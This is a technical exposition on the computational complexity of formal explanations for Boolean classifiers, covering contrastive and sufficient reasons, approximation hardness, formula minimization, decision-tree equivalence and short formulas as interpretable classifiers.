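The counterfactual contrastive answer to why the iris was classified as a versicolor and not a virginica is that its petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. With petals of the same length but wider than 1.65 cm, it would have been classified as a virginica. The paper's prose says instead that petals longer than 4.75 cm would have made it a virginica, but this does not match the formulas. According to the global answer, the flower would still be classified as a versicolor if only the result of the 4.75 cm length test changed.

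The solutions to the two counterfactual problems changed the same features in all three cases, unlike in the pelican example. Three items and at most seven features are too few to show how often the solutions would disagree. A global contrast can be hard to use even for a small tree. In the glass example, its context is empty and each class needs four clauses of two literals.

### Lipton's difference condition

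The framework draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton. His *Making a Difference* argues that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires a cause of P with no corresponding cause in the case of Q. If Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not, Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones did not have syphilis. The right explanation depends on the comparison. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but a lack of food reserves may explain why India had a famine and another drought-stricken country did not.

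The contrastive explanation problem behaves the same way. When we compare the accepted applicant (1,1,0) with (1,0,1), one answer cites the guarantor and puts the income in the context. When we compare the same applicant with (0,1,0), the difference is the income, and the guarantor can go in the context. If both inputs are complete and the answers are in CNF, every clause of θ is true of the accepted applicant and false of the rejected one, as Lipton's condition requires.

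What the condition requires is less clear when there is only one input. Lipton concedes that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases. If we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is no second thermometer in which to look for a missing cause. The two counterfactual problems supply an imagined case, but in the pelican example each meets only part of Lipton's requirement. The difference problem matches old and new values exactly, but one of the differences is the bird's large size, which has nothing to do with why it is a pelican. The contrastive version gives only the pouch as the reason for "pelican", but the grey wing in its reason for "seagull" has no counterpart on the pelican side.

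The framework is stricter than Lipton's account in another respect. Lipton values contrasts partly because they let us cite what made the difference without listing everything else the outcome depended on, which he calls "sufficiency on the cheap". Geibinger and colleagues require that θ ∧ χ guarantee the decision. To get an answer closer to Lipton's, one can compute all three formulas and report only θ and θ′.

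### Contrasts between individuals in a knowledge base

*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) defines contrastive explanations for description logics, which express facts about individuals, their classes and the relations between them. In one example, a hiring process interviews qualified candidates who have a journal publication, and candidates are qualified if they lead a group or have funding. Alice gets an interview and Bob does not. Separate explanations might cite the group Alice leads and Bob's lack of funding, which are different criteria. The contrastive explanation instead applies the same pattern to both people. Each has published something, but only Alice's publication is in a journal and only Alice has funding.

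*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that translating Lipton's condition directly into description logic leaves out too much. In its example, a company hires qualified AI experts, and anyone who publishes on an AI topic counts as an AI expert. Bob is qualified but publishes in mathematics, so the company would hire him if mathematics were an AI topic. The missing fact that mathematics is an AI topic does not show the connection to Bob, so the explanation must also include the known fact that he publishes in mathematics. Mahmood and colleagues therefore list known and missing facts separately. They also cancel facts that differ only in the name, such as "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified".

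Comparing two individuals can be much easier here than in the propositional framework. In the simple description logic EL, one can take any minimal justification for Alice, replace her name with Bob's and check which of the resulting facts are missing. This takes polynomial time and gives the closest possible match between the two sides, though not necessarily the shortest explanation. If the question instead contrasts two classes for the same individual, deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete.

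Mahmood and colleagues tested the renaming method on 41 knowledge bases, with five randomly chosen questions for each. On average, it took 0.4 seconds and the explanations contained one missing fact. The speed is encouraging, but the two individuals being compared usually had little in common, with an average overlap of 13.5%, and Lipton's account works best for comparisons between similar cases.

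## How the difficulty depends on the classifier and on the guarantee

Finding the shortest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the classifier can be any formula, but many classifiers have a more restricted form. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the complexity of explaining decision trees, linear classifiers (neural networks with a single threshold unit) and neural networks in general. Bassan and colleagues added ensembles, in which several models vote. Both papers measure the size of a reason by its number of features, so negations don't add to it.

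The last column of the table covers a different task, counting the accepted inputs that share certain feature values. #P ("sharp P") is the class of counting problems such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. Complexity theorists believe its complete problems are harder than any problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

| Classifier | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | Minimum sufficient reason | Minimum contrastive reason | Counting |
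|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | P | NP-complete | P | P |
| Linear classifier | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| Tree ensemble | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear classifier, we can rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision. The running example φ accepts when 2p + q − r ≥ 2. For the accepted input (1,1,0), changing p would lower the sum by 2, and changing q or r would lower it by 1. We find a minimum sufficient reason by fixing features in this order until the sum reaches the threshold even if the others take their worst values. Fixing only p leaves a worst case of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, which is too low, but fixing p and q raises it to 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. We find a minimum contrastive reason by changing features in the same order until the decision changes. Here, changing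 p is enough. Counting is harder because it depends on how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues showed that it becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast method can approximate the count for any weights.

For a decision tree, we can find the smallest change by looking at each leaf with the opposite decision and counting the tests on its path that come out differently for the applicant. We then choose the leaf with the lowest count.

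Neural networks can compute any Boolean formula, so the hardness results for formulas also apply to them. With inputs 0 and 1, a unit that outputs max(0, x + y − 1) computes x ∧ y, and a unit that outputs max(0, 1 − x) computes ¬x. Even finding the smallest change to an input that flips the decision is hard. For example, a city might want a camera at one or both ends of every street. The formula has a feature for each junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera, and a clause x ∨ y for every street between junctions x and y. It rejects the input with no cameras, and the smallest change that makes it accept is the smallest set of cameras that covers every street. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

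Subset-minimal reasons are also hard to find for networks and tree ensembles, because finding one reveals whether the classifier is constant. The reason is empty exactly when it is, and deciding whether a classifier is constant is a coNP problem.

### Why minimum reasons are hard for a decision tree

It is easy to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a tree's decision. We follow every branch that agrees with the applicant on those features and check that none ends in the opposite decision. A sufficient reason for an acceptance must therefore include, for each path to a rejecting leaf, at least one feature whose value on that path differs from the applicant's. The difficult part is finding the smallest such set.

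Barceló and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard by a reduction from the dominating set problem for directed graphs without cycles. Suppose one-way roads connect four villages, leading downhill from A to B and C, and from B and C to D. A fire station serves its own village and every village that a road from there leads to directly. The dominating set problem here is to serve all four villages with as few stations as possible.

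The tree has a feature for each village. It tests the features from the bottom of the hill upwards, in the order d, c, b, a, until it reaches a village whose feature is false. It then tests the features of the villages with a road into that village and accepts if at least one is true.

| First false feature | The tree accepts if |
|---|---|
| d | b or c is true |
| c | a is true |
| b | a is true |
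| a | never |
| none | always |

Every feature is true in the input to be explained. A set of features is a sufficient reason for the classifier to accept this input exactly when stations in the corresponding villages serve everyone.

Suppose first that the stations serve every village, and fix the features of the villages with stations to true. Whatever the other features are, the first village with a false feature has no station, so it must get its service from a station in another village that has a road to it. That other village's feature is true, so the tree accepts.

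Now suppose that the stations do not serve some village V. Consider the input in which the features of the stations and of all villages that the tree tests before V are true, and all other features are false. The tree reaches V and then tests the villages with a road into V. These lie uphill from V, so the tree has not tested them earlier, and none of them has a station. All their features are therefore false, so the tree rejects.

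In the example, A needs its own station because no road leads there. One more station is needed for D, so {a,d} is a minimum sufficient reason. Since the roads lead only downhill, no path tests the same feature twice, and the tree has at most about n² tests for n villages.

### How close a fast method can come

The rejecting paths of a decision tree give a CNF, so the fast greedy method for CNFs also works for trees. It comes within a factor of 1 + ln m of the minimum, where m is the number of rejecting paths.

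Unless P equals NP, this is the best possible up to a constant factor. In the set cover problem, we choose as few of the given sets as possible so that together they contain every element. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that approximating set cover within a factor of c · ln N is NP-hard for every c < 1, where N is the number of elements. Set cover becomes a dominating set problem if we make each set and each element a village, build a road from each set to each of its elements, and add one more village with a road to every set. The reduction from dominating sets preserves sizes exactly, so the hardness carries over.

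For arbitrary formulas, and therefore for neural networks, approximation is almost hopeless. Suppose we want to know whether a formula α with v features is valid. We can assume that α is true when all its features are true, since otherwise it is clearly not valid. Make N copies of α with separate features, add a new feature x₀, and let the classifier be

x₀ ∧ α₁ ∧ … ∧ α_N.

We ask why the classifier accepts the input that makes every feature true. If α is valid, x₀ alone is a sufficient reason. If α is not valid, each copy of α can become false unless we fix at least one of its features, so a sufficient reason needs at least N + 1 features. With v = 100 and N = 10,000, the classifier has about a million features, and we could use any method that always came within a factor of 10,000 of the minimum to decide whether α is valid.

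With more copies, the same argument rules out every factor of the form d^(1−ε), where d is the number of features and ε > 0, unless P = NP. Fixing all the features trivially achieves a factor of d for any non-constant classifier.

### Limits that make the problem tractable

The hardness of explaining ensembles could come from the number of models, their size or the length of the explanation. Parameterized complexity is the study of how running time grows with such a quantity, called a parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where k is the parameter, n is the size of the input and the exponent c does not depend on k. Some other problems can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, but with an exponent that grows with k. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, 2ᵏ · n is about a million steps, while nᵏ is 10³⁰.

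*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to decision trees, rule sets, rule lists and their ensembles. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the input determines the output. The paper's algorithms have access to the whole model, whereas Ordyniak's 2023 work dealt with explanations computed from samples of a black box. The table combines the paper's results with those of Bassan and colleagues on ensembles. "FPT" stands for fixed-parameter tractable, and "slow P" means polynomial with an exponent that grows with the number of trees.

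| Classifier | Subset-minimal sufficient | Minimum sufficient | Minimum contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few trees of any size | slow P | NP-hard | slow P |
| Many small trees | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Few small trees | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Two linear models | coNP-hard | coNP-hard; Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five | NP-complete |
| Rule list with few rules | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Rule list with many short rules | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard; FPT if the change is also small |

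A few trees are manageable because we can merge them into one. We attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. We then label each leaf of the merged tree with the majority decision of the original leaves on its path. The numbers of leaves multiply. Three trees with 100 leaves each and 30 trees with 10 leaves each both have 300 leaves in total, but merging gives at most a million leaves in the first case and up to 10³⁰ in the second. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is still NP-hard after merging, but a satisfiability solver can search for one directly.

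Linear models behave differently, and even an ensemble of just two can be hard to explain. Suppose one model accepts if 3a + 5b + 8c + 13d is at least 16, and another accepts if the same sum is at most 16. A majority of two models requires both votes, so the ensemble accepts exactly when the sum is 16. Explaining why it rejects the input with all features false means finding weights that add up to 16, such as 3 and 13. In general this is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. The hard cases need weights with many digits, because with small whole-number weights a program can list all the possible sums.

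For a single decision tree, limiting the explanation to k features helps only a little. We can try all sets of k features, but Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding a minimum sufficient reason is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter, which is strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

Rule lists are harder to explain than trees, even though they look just as readable. Any DNF is a rule list in which every term leads to acceptance and the default is rejection, so checking a sufficient reason for an acceptance can require testing whether a DNF is valid. Contrastive reasons are easier to find if the rules are short and few features change. The algorithm of Ordyniak and colleagues picks a rule with the opposite decision and changes the features needed to make it fit. If an earlier rule still fits, at least one of its features must change as well, so the algorithm tries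 each in turn and repeats the process. If rules have at most four conditions and we allow at most three changes, there are at most 4³ = 64 sequences of choices for each target rule.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A guarantee for every input can require long explanations, so several authors allow exceptions. A set of features is a δ-sufficient reason if the classifier makes the same decision with probability at least δ when we keep the applicant's values for these features and choose the others at random. In the simplest version, each of the other features is true with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. When δ = 1, these are ordinary sufficient reasons. In the running example, a steady income alone is a ¾-sufficient reason for accepting (1,1,0), because φ accepts three of the four inputs with a steady income. The probability is over these random inputs, not over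 actual loan applicants, among whom missed payments may be rare.

Allowing exceptions has an unexpected side effect. Let x₁ stand for "asks for a large loan" and x₂ for "offers collateral". The classifier ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ rejects only large loans without collateral. It accepts the applicant (1,1), who asks for a large loan and offers collateral.

| Fixed features | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
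| x₁ | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

Fixing x₁ lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because a large loan counts against the applicant. This cannot happen with an exact guarantee, which still holds after we fix more features.

The deletion procedure depends on that fact. Suppose δ = 3/4 and the procedure considers x₂ first. Removing x₂ would leave x₁ alone, which gives probability 1/2, so the procedure keeps x₂. It then removes x₁, because x₂ alone gives probability 1, and stops with {x₂}. But {x₂} is not subset-minimal, since the empty set already reaches 3/4. The procedure kept x₂ because it was needed alongside x₁, but x₂ is no longer needed once x₁ is removed.

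In this example, a second pass would remove x₂, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where repeating the procedure does not help. The classifier has three features. It rejects an input when exactly two are true and accepts it otherwise. For the accepted input (1,1,1), the probability of acceptance is 1 if we fix all three features, 1/2 if we fix one or two, and 5/8 if we fix none. With δ = 5/8, we cannot remove any single feature from the full set, but we can remove all three at once.

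Allowing exceptions also makes the worst case harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) considered classifiers given as formulas and any δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1. They proved that deciding whether there is a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features is complete for NP^PP. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true, and NP^PP contains problems of deciding whether some choice makes a condition of this kind hold. The "for all" of Σ₂ᵖ thus becomes "for most". By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ. The completeness proof uses duplicate features, like the twins in the proof of Jaakkola and colleagues.

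Much of this extra difficulty comes from probabilities extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore consider a version of the problem that only requires distinguishing a probability of at least δ from one of at most δ − γ, for some gap γ. Random sampling can do this. For example, about 3,700 samples are enough to distinguish 95% from 90% with a 1% chance of error, regardless of the number of features. But finding a small set remains hard even with the gap, because no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−ε) of the minimum size unless P equals NP.

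For a decision tree, we can compute the probability exactly by adding up the probabilities of the leaves. Arenas and colleagues nevertheless proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimum δ-sufficient reasons for trees, for any fixed δ. More surprisingly, under the same assumption, no such algorithm finds subset-minimal ones when δ is part of the input, although the deletion procedure finds them in polynomial time when δ = 1.

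They also identified two kinds of trees for which the problem is easier. If each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, even a minimum reason can be found in polynomial time. If the tree is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from false to true never turns an acceptance into a rejection, a subset-minimal reason can be found in polynomial time. In a monotone tree, fixing a feature to true never lowers the probability of acceptance, and fixing one to false never raises it. To explain an acceptance, we can therefore drop all the false features and then apply the deletion procedure to the true ones.

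### Averaging over all inputs

The problem with the deletion procedure disappears if we average over all inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, consider a set S of features without fixing their values. They pick a random input x, then a second random input that agrees with x on S. If the classifier gives both the same decision with probability at least δ, S is a global δ-sufficient reason.

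For ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ and the empty set, the classifier accepts both inputs with probability (3/4)² and rejects both with probability (1/4)², so they agree with probability 5/8. For S = {x₁}, this rises to 3/4, because the classifier accepts every small loan, so two inputs with x₁ = 0 always agree, while two inputs with x₁ = 1 agree half the time. Fixing x₁ still lowers the probability by 1/4 for the applicant (1,1), but raises it by 1/4 for each of the other three inputs.

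Adding a feature to S never lowers this average. Consider all inputs with the same values on S, and let a be the share of them that the classifier accepts. Two of these inputs agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Fixing another feature t divides them into two groups with acceptance rates g₁ and g₀. If P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of the two values of t, the average probability of agreement rises by

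2 · P₁ · P₀ · (g₁ − g₀)²,

which is never negative. For S = ∅ and t = x₁, this is 2 · ½ · ½ · (½ − 1)² = 1/8, exactly the increase from 5/8 to 3/4.

Since the average never falls, the deletion procedure produces a subset-minimal set. It runs in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for neural networks and other models if the random inputs come from a fixed data set. Bassan, Huang and Katz also showed that the corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles, even with such a data set. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set within any bounded factor, even if the data set has only one input.

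Using a data set makes the result less meaningful. If every row is different, a few features may be enough to identify each row, and the probability is then 1 because no other row has the same values for those features. An application number, for example, would be a perfect one-feature explanation of any classifier. A global reason can also show a regulator which features usually settle the decision, but those features may not settle it for a particular applicant.

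If no exceptions are allowed, a global reason must settle the decision for every input, and there is only one subset-minimal solution. It consists of all the features that ever affect the decision, which may be every feature. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* reports that finding a small set of this kind is easier than finding a small reason for a single decision for trees and networks, but harder for linear classifiers. The task is hard for linear classifiers partly because a feature with a small weight matters only if the other features can bring the sum very close to the threshold, and checking this is again a kind of subset sum problem.

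### From cheap explanations to interpretability

People often say that decision trees and linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks, without defining "interpretable". Barceló and colleagues use complexity to make this claim precise. Their argument runs as follows:

1. We interpret a model's decision by asking questions about it, such as which features were sufficient or what the smallest change to the decision would require.
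2. If a question is cheaper to answer for one class of models than for another, the first class is more interpretable with respect to that question.
3. Minimum sufficient reasons and minimum contrastive reasons are cheaper to compute for trees and linear classifiers than for neural networks, assuming that P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ are all different.
4. Therefore trees and linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks with respect to these questions.

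A question is easier for one kind of model than for another if it belongs to some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger class for the second. Barceló and colleagues also used this approach to compare networks of different depths, and proved that finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36, provided that the weights have few digits and certain parameterized complexity classes are different. The method only separates networks whose depths differ by a large factor.

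The third premise is a theorem, so the argument depends mainly on the second, which Barceló and colleagues adopt as a definition. A referee in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) objected that nothing in the paper shows the definition is adequate. Barceló and colleagues reply that they do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. They present the work as a test of whether a formal notion agrees with common opinion. Their notion agrees with common opinion about neural networks, but this is limited support, since almost any measure that penalizes expressive models would rank neural networks last.

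Worst-case complexity may also not reflect how hard it is to explain the models people use. Two linear models are hard to explain only if their weights have many digits, and solvers can often explain large forests despite the hardness results. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the parameters that determine the difficulty in practice. The results on few trees and short rules partly do this, but merging trees is not feasible for a forest of a hundred.

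The ranking also depends on the question. Finding minimum sufficient reasons is easier for linear classifiers than for trees, but counting accepted inputs is easier for trees. Another NeurIPS referee asked why a sufficient reason should have to be minimum. If a subset-minimal one is good enough, trees are no longer hard. The same referee pointed out that a DNF without negations is easy to read, but that minimum reasons for its rejections are NP-hard to find. The definition requires every comparison to name the question, so it gives no overall ranking. Barceló and colleagues leave a definition that does not depend on particular questions to future work.

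*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves NP-hardness results that apply equally to models as different as rule lists, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Some questions are hard even for decision trees. According to *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025), it is easy to determine whether a given feature occurs in some subset-minimal sufficient reason for a tree's decision, but it is NP-complete to decide whether several given features occur together in one, and #P-complete to count the reasons that contain a given feature.

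Hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the tree, so these results are consistent with the experience that anyone can read a small tree. With five features there are only 32 inputs, so we can answer any of these questions by listing them. The tests on the applicant's path through a tree also give a sufficient reason without any search, though this reason can be longer than necessary. For example, the tree for φ that tests p, then q, then r uses all three features to accept (1,0,0), although p ∧ ¬r is enough.

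An explanation can be easy to compute but too long for a person to use. Consider a linear classifier that accepts when at least 501 of 1,001 features are true. If all of them are true, any 501 features form a minimum sufficient reason, so a computer can find one immediately.

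## Explaining a whole classifier with one short formula

The general explanation problem is to find the shortest formula equivalent to a whole classifier. In propositional logic, this is the minimum equivalent expression problem, which complexity theorists studied long before anyone applied it to classifiers.

### Shortening a formula step by step

The decision tree that tests p, then q, then r computes the running example φ. Its two accepting paths give the DNF

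(p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r),

which has size 11. We can shorten it in three steps.

1. An applicant with p and ¬r satisfies the first term if q is true and the second if q is false. So p ∧ ¬r alone guarantees acceptance, and we can add it as a third term.
2. The term p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r entails the new term, so we no longer need it. Removing it leaves (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬r), of size 8.
3. Both terms contain p. Taking it outside the bracket gives p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r), of size 6, and no equivalent formula is smaller.

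Steps 1 and 2 belong to the Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. It finds all prime implicants of a formula, here p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬r, and then picks the fewest that together cover every accepted input, which gives a minimum DNF.

Step 3 allows formulas that are not in DNF, and there is no similar recipe for it. For a single decision, we only need to search the subconjunctions of the input's literals, but a shortest formula for a whole classifier can nest ∧, ∨ and ¬ in any way. If we search only DNFs, the formula we find can be much longer than the shortest one, because some short formulas are equivalent only to exponentially long DNFs.

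### The complexity of minimization

The yes-or-no version is to decide whether a given formula has an equivalent of size at most k. This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because it has the form "there is a short formula that agrees with the given one on all assignments." Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer had problems of this kind in mind when they introduced the polynomial hierarchy in 1972. Proving that minimization is as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ took much longer, because a hardness proof has to show that certain formulas have no short equivalent of any shape. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in 2011.

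They measure size by the number of occurrences of feature symbols. For a formula with s occurrences, Jaakkola and colleagues' measure gives 2s − 1 plus the number of negations. Counting the negations does not make the problem easier, which can be shown by replacing each symbol of a non-constant formula φ with a conjunction of m copies.

- If φ has an equivalent with k occurrences, the new formula has one with mk occurrences and at most k negations. Its size is at most 2mk − 1 + k.
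- If every equivalent of φ has at least k + 1 occurrences, every equivalent of the new formula has at least m(k + 1). Otherwise we could keep only the rarest copy of each symbol, set the other copies to true and get an equivalent of φ that is too short. The size is therefore at least 2mk − 1 + 2m.

With m = k, the two cases never overlap, so a method that minimizes one measure also answers questions about the other.

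Buchfuhrer and Umans used Turing reductions, which are more permissive than the many-one reductions in the earlier hardness proofs. In a Turing reduction we can ask many questions and combine the answers freely, whereas in a many-one reduction we can ask only one question and must use its answer unchanged. For example, a Turing reduction lets us find out whether α is satisfiable by asking whether ¬α is valid and reversing the answer. No many-one reduction from satisfiability to validity exists unless NP equals coNP.

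Either kind of reduction is enough to show that minimization has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (2026) proved that many-one reductions also suffice to show Σ₂ᵖ-completeness, which had been an open question.

### When are two decision trees the same classifier?

Two decision trees can make the same decision on every input but test the features in a different order. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) show in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that this order can affect how important a feature appears. A tree for x₁ ∧ x₂ can test either feature first. If each feature is true half the time, Gini importance, a common measure, is twice as high for the feature tested second, although the order is arbitrary.

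Duplicates are also very common. For four data sets, McTavish and colleagues listed all trees of depth at most 3 that score nearly as well as the best one. Removing duplicates left only 8% to 20% of the trees in each list. For the COMPAS data on people released from prison, the lists contained an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different classifiers.

To find duplicates, they turn each tree into a minimum DNF with the Quine–McCluskey method and check whether two trees have the same terms. The difficulty is that a classifier can have several minimum DNFs. For instance, the classifier that accepts unless p, q and r all have the same value has two:

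(p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (q ∧ ¬r) ∨ (r ∧ ¬p) and (¬p ∧ q) ∨ (¬q ∧ r) ∨ (¬r ∧ p).

If the program returned different DNFs for two equivalent trees, it would fail to detect that they are equivalent. McTavish and colleagues therefore sort the prime implicants and require the program to choose among them deterministically. They prove that under these conditions two trees get the same DNF exactly when they are equivalent.

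Each term of the DNF is a PI-explanation, so we can explain an acceptance by reading off a term that the input satisfies. A second DNF, built from the rejecting leaves, explains rejections in the same way. DNFs also help when data is missing. If a tree tests x₁ first and x₁ is unknown, we can't follow a path past that test, even if x₂ is false and the answer has to be a rejection. After deleting half of all feature values at random, McTavish and colleagues could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases with DNFs as by following paths through the tree.

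Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that the method can take exponential time even when the tree is small. Their counterexample is a tree that tests features in pairs. If both features in a pair are false, the tree rejects. If exactly one is true, it accepts. If both are true, it moves on to the next pair, and after the last pair a single remaining feature decides. With r pairs, the tree has 6r + 3 nodes and only 2r + 1 accepting leaves, so a DNF with 2r + 1 terms exists. But there are 3 · 2ʳ − 2 prime implicants for acceptance, and the Quine–McCluskey method lists all of them before choosing which to include in the formula. The table gives running times for the software that McTavish and colleagues used.

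| Pairs | Nodes | Features | Prime implicants for acceptance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 22 | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 33 | 11 | 94 | 40 seconds |
| 6 | 39 | 13 | 190 | 46 minutes |
| 7 | 45 | 15 | 382 | unfinished after 42 hours |

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's alternative tests whether two trees are equivalent without minimization. It compares each path of one tree with every path of the other that ends in a different decision. Two such paths conflict if some feature must be true on one and false on the other. If they don't conflict, some input follows both paths, and the trees classify it differently. The trees are therefore equivalent exactly when every such pair conflicts.

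A second tree for φ tests r first, then p, and then q if both are true. Ten pairs of paths have opposite decisions, and all ten conflict. If we changed the second tree to accept when r and p are true and q is false, that path would be compatible with the first tree's rejecting path p ∧ ¬q ∧ r, and the trees would disagree on the input (1,0,1). Checking all such pairs for conflicts takes polynomial time. It took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes and just under eight minutes for trees with 6,003.

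The second objection is about correctness. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that McTavish and colleagues' method works if both of its conditions hold, but point out that nobody has formally proved that the software is deterministic. McTavish and colleagues told them that they had inspected and tested the code. Even if the software were not deterministic, it could only miss duplicates and would never treat two different classifiers as equivalent.

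McTavish and colleagues had already argued that minimization takes little computation for small trees, which is true in their main experiments. A tree of depth 3 makes at most seven different tests, so its truth table has at most 128 rows. A standard form also makes it easy to group thousands of trees without comparing them in pairs. For larger trees, the objection is decisive, and comparing paths is the better way to test equivalence.

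The path comparison does not solve the general explanation problem, because it produces no short formula and works only when both classifiers are trees. Checking whether a tree is equivalent to a proposed DNF is coNP-complete, since a tree that always accepts is equivalent to a DNF exactly when the DNF is valid.

### The most accurate formula of each size

An equivalent formula must agree with the classifier even on inputs that rarely occur, which can make it very long. In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) instead limit the formula's size and minimize its error. They start with a table of cases with yes-or-no features and a target attribute, such as whether a borrower is safe. For each size limit, a solver finds the formula that disagrees with the target on the fewest cases.

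With a high length limit, the formula starts to fit accidents of the data. Suppose that 70% of all people with a certain combination of features are safe borrowers. Any formula classifies them all the same way, so the best it can do is accept them and be wrong 30% of the time. If the data contains only two such people, they differ with probability 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.42. The best formula for the data is then wrong about one of them, and otherwise about neither. Its expected error on the data is therefore 21%, although no formula can have an error below 30% on all such people. With only one such person in the data, the error on the data would be zero.

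Jaakkola and colleagues prove a bound on this effect. With k features there are 2ᵏ combinations. If we draw n cases at random, the lowest error that any formula achieves on the data is, on average, below the lowest achievable error in the population by at most

½ · √(2ᵏ / n).

The share of safe borrowers in a sample of m people typically deviates from the true share by at most 1/(2√m), and the bound adds up these deviations over all combinations of feature values. For three features and 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. For ten features it exceeds 0.5, which makes it uninformative. The actual gap can also be large. It is at least about 13 percentage points when there are far more combinations than cases, the cases are spread thinly across them, and the target is a coin flip.

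The bound applies to features chosen in advance. The credit data has 68 features, which give 50,116 sets of three, and choosing the set that fits best adds to the risk of overfitting. Jaakkola and colleagues therefore also split each data set into two random halves, search for formulas on one half and measure their error on the other. As the size limit grows, the error keeps falling on the first half but levels off on the second, and they stop around that point.

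The table shows the results for the first split. The last column is the approximate error of always guessing the more common class. The remaining comparison figures come from other publications.

| Data set | Cases | Features | Formula size | Formula error | Naive Bayes | Neural network | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 68 | 6 | 27% | 25% | 24% | 30% |
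| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 8 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.2%* | 35% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 7 | 14% | 10% | 4% | 36% |

*The best result in a comparison of many methods, including neural networks.

Naive Bayes is a simple statistical classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. The German credit formula is the one about negative balances, long loans and managerial jobs. The breast cancer formula classifies a tumor as benign unless its cell shape score is above the median and either its cell size score is also above the median or its clump thickness and bare nuclei scores both are. The ionosphere formula combines four radar readings. It is equally short but hard to put into words, because the features mean little to a non-specialist.

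The breast cancer result is the most impressive, since a formula with four yes-or-no features has an error rate within about two points of those of much more complex models. The credit result is weaker than it looks. Labeling every borrower safe would give an error rate of 30%, and the formula improves on that by only three points. With 500 test cases, its measured error rate has a standard error of about two points. On the ionosphere data, the formula makes more than three times as many errors as the neural network, partly because it uses only whether each reading is above the median.

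All three error rates are also somewhat optimistic, because Jaakkola and colleagues used the same held-out cases to choose the formula's size and to report its error.

### Choosing the thresholds during the search

The median is an arbitrary threshold. In *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) let the solver choose a threshold for each numerical feature while it searches for the formula. In a second variant, the solver chooses an interval. They also correct the problem with the held-out cases by setting aside a tenth of the data for the final test. They search for formulas on 70% of the remaining cases and use the other 30% to choose the formula's size, stopping when two successive sizes both do worse than the best so far. They then search again at the chosen size using the full nine tenths. They repeat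 the whole procedure ten times, setting aside a different tenth each time.

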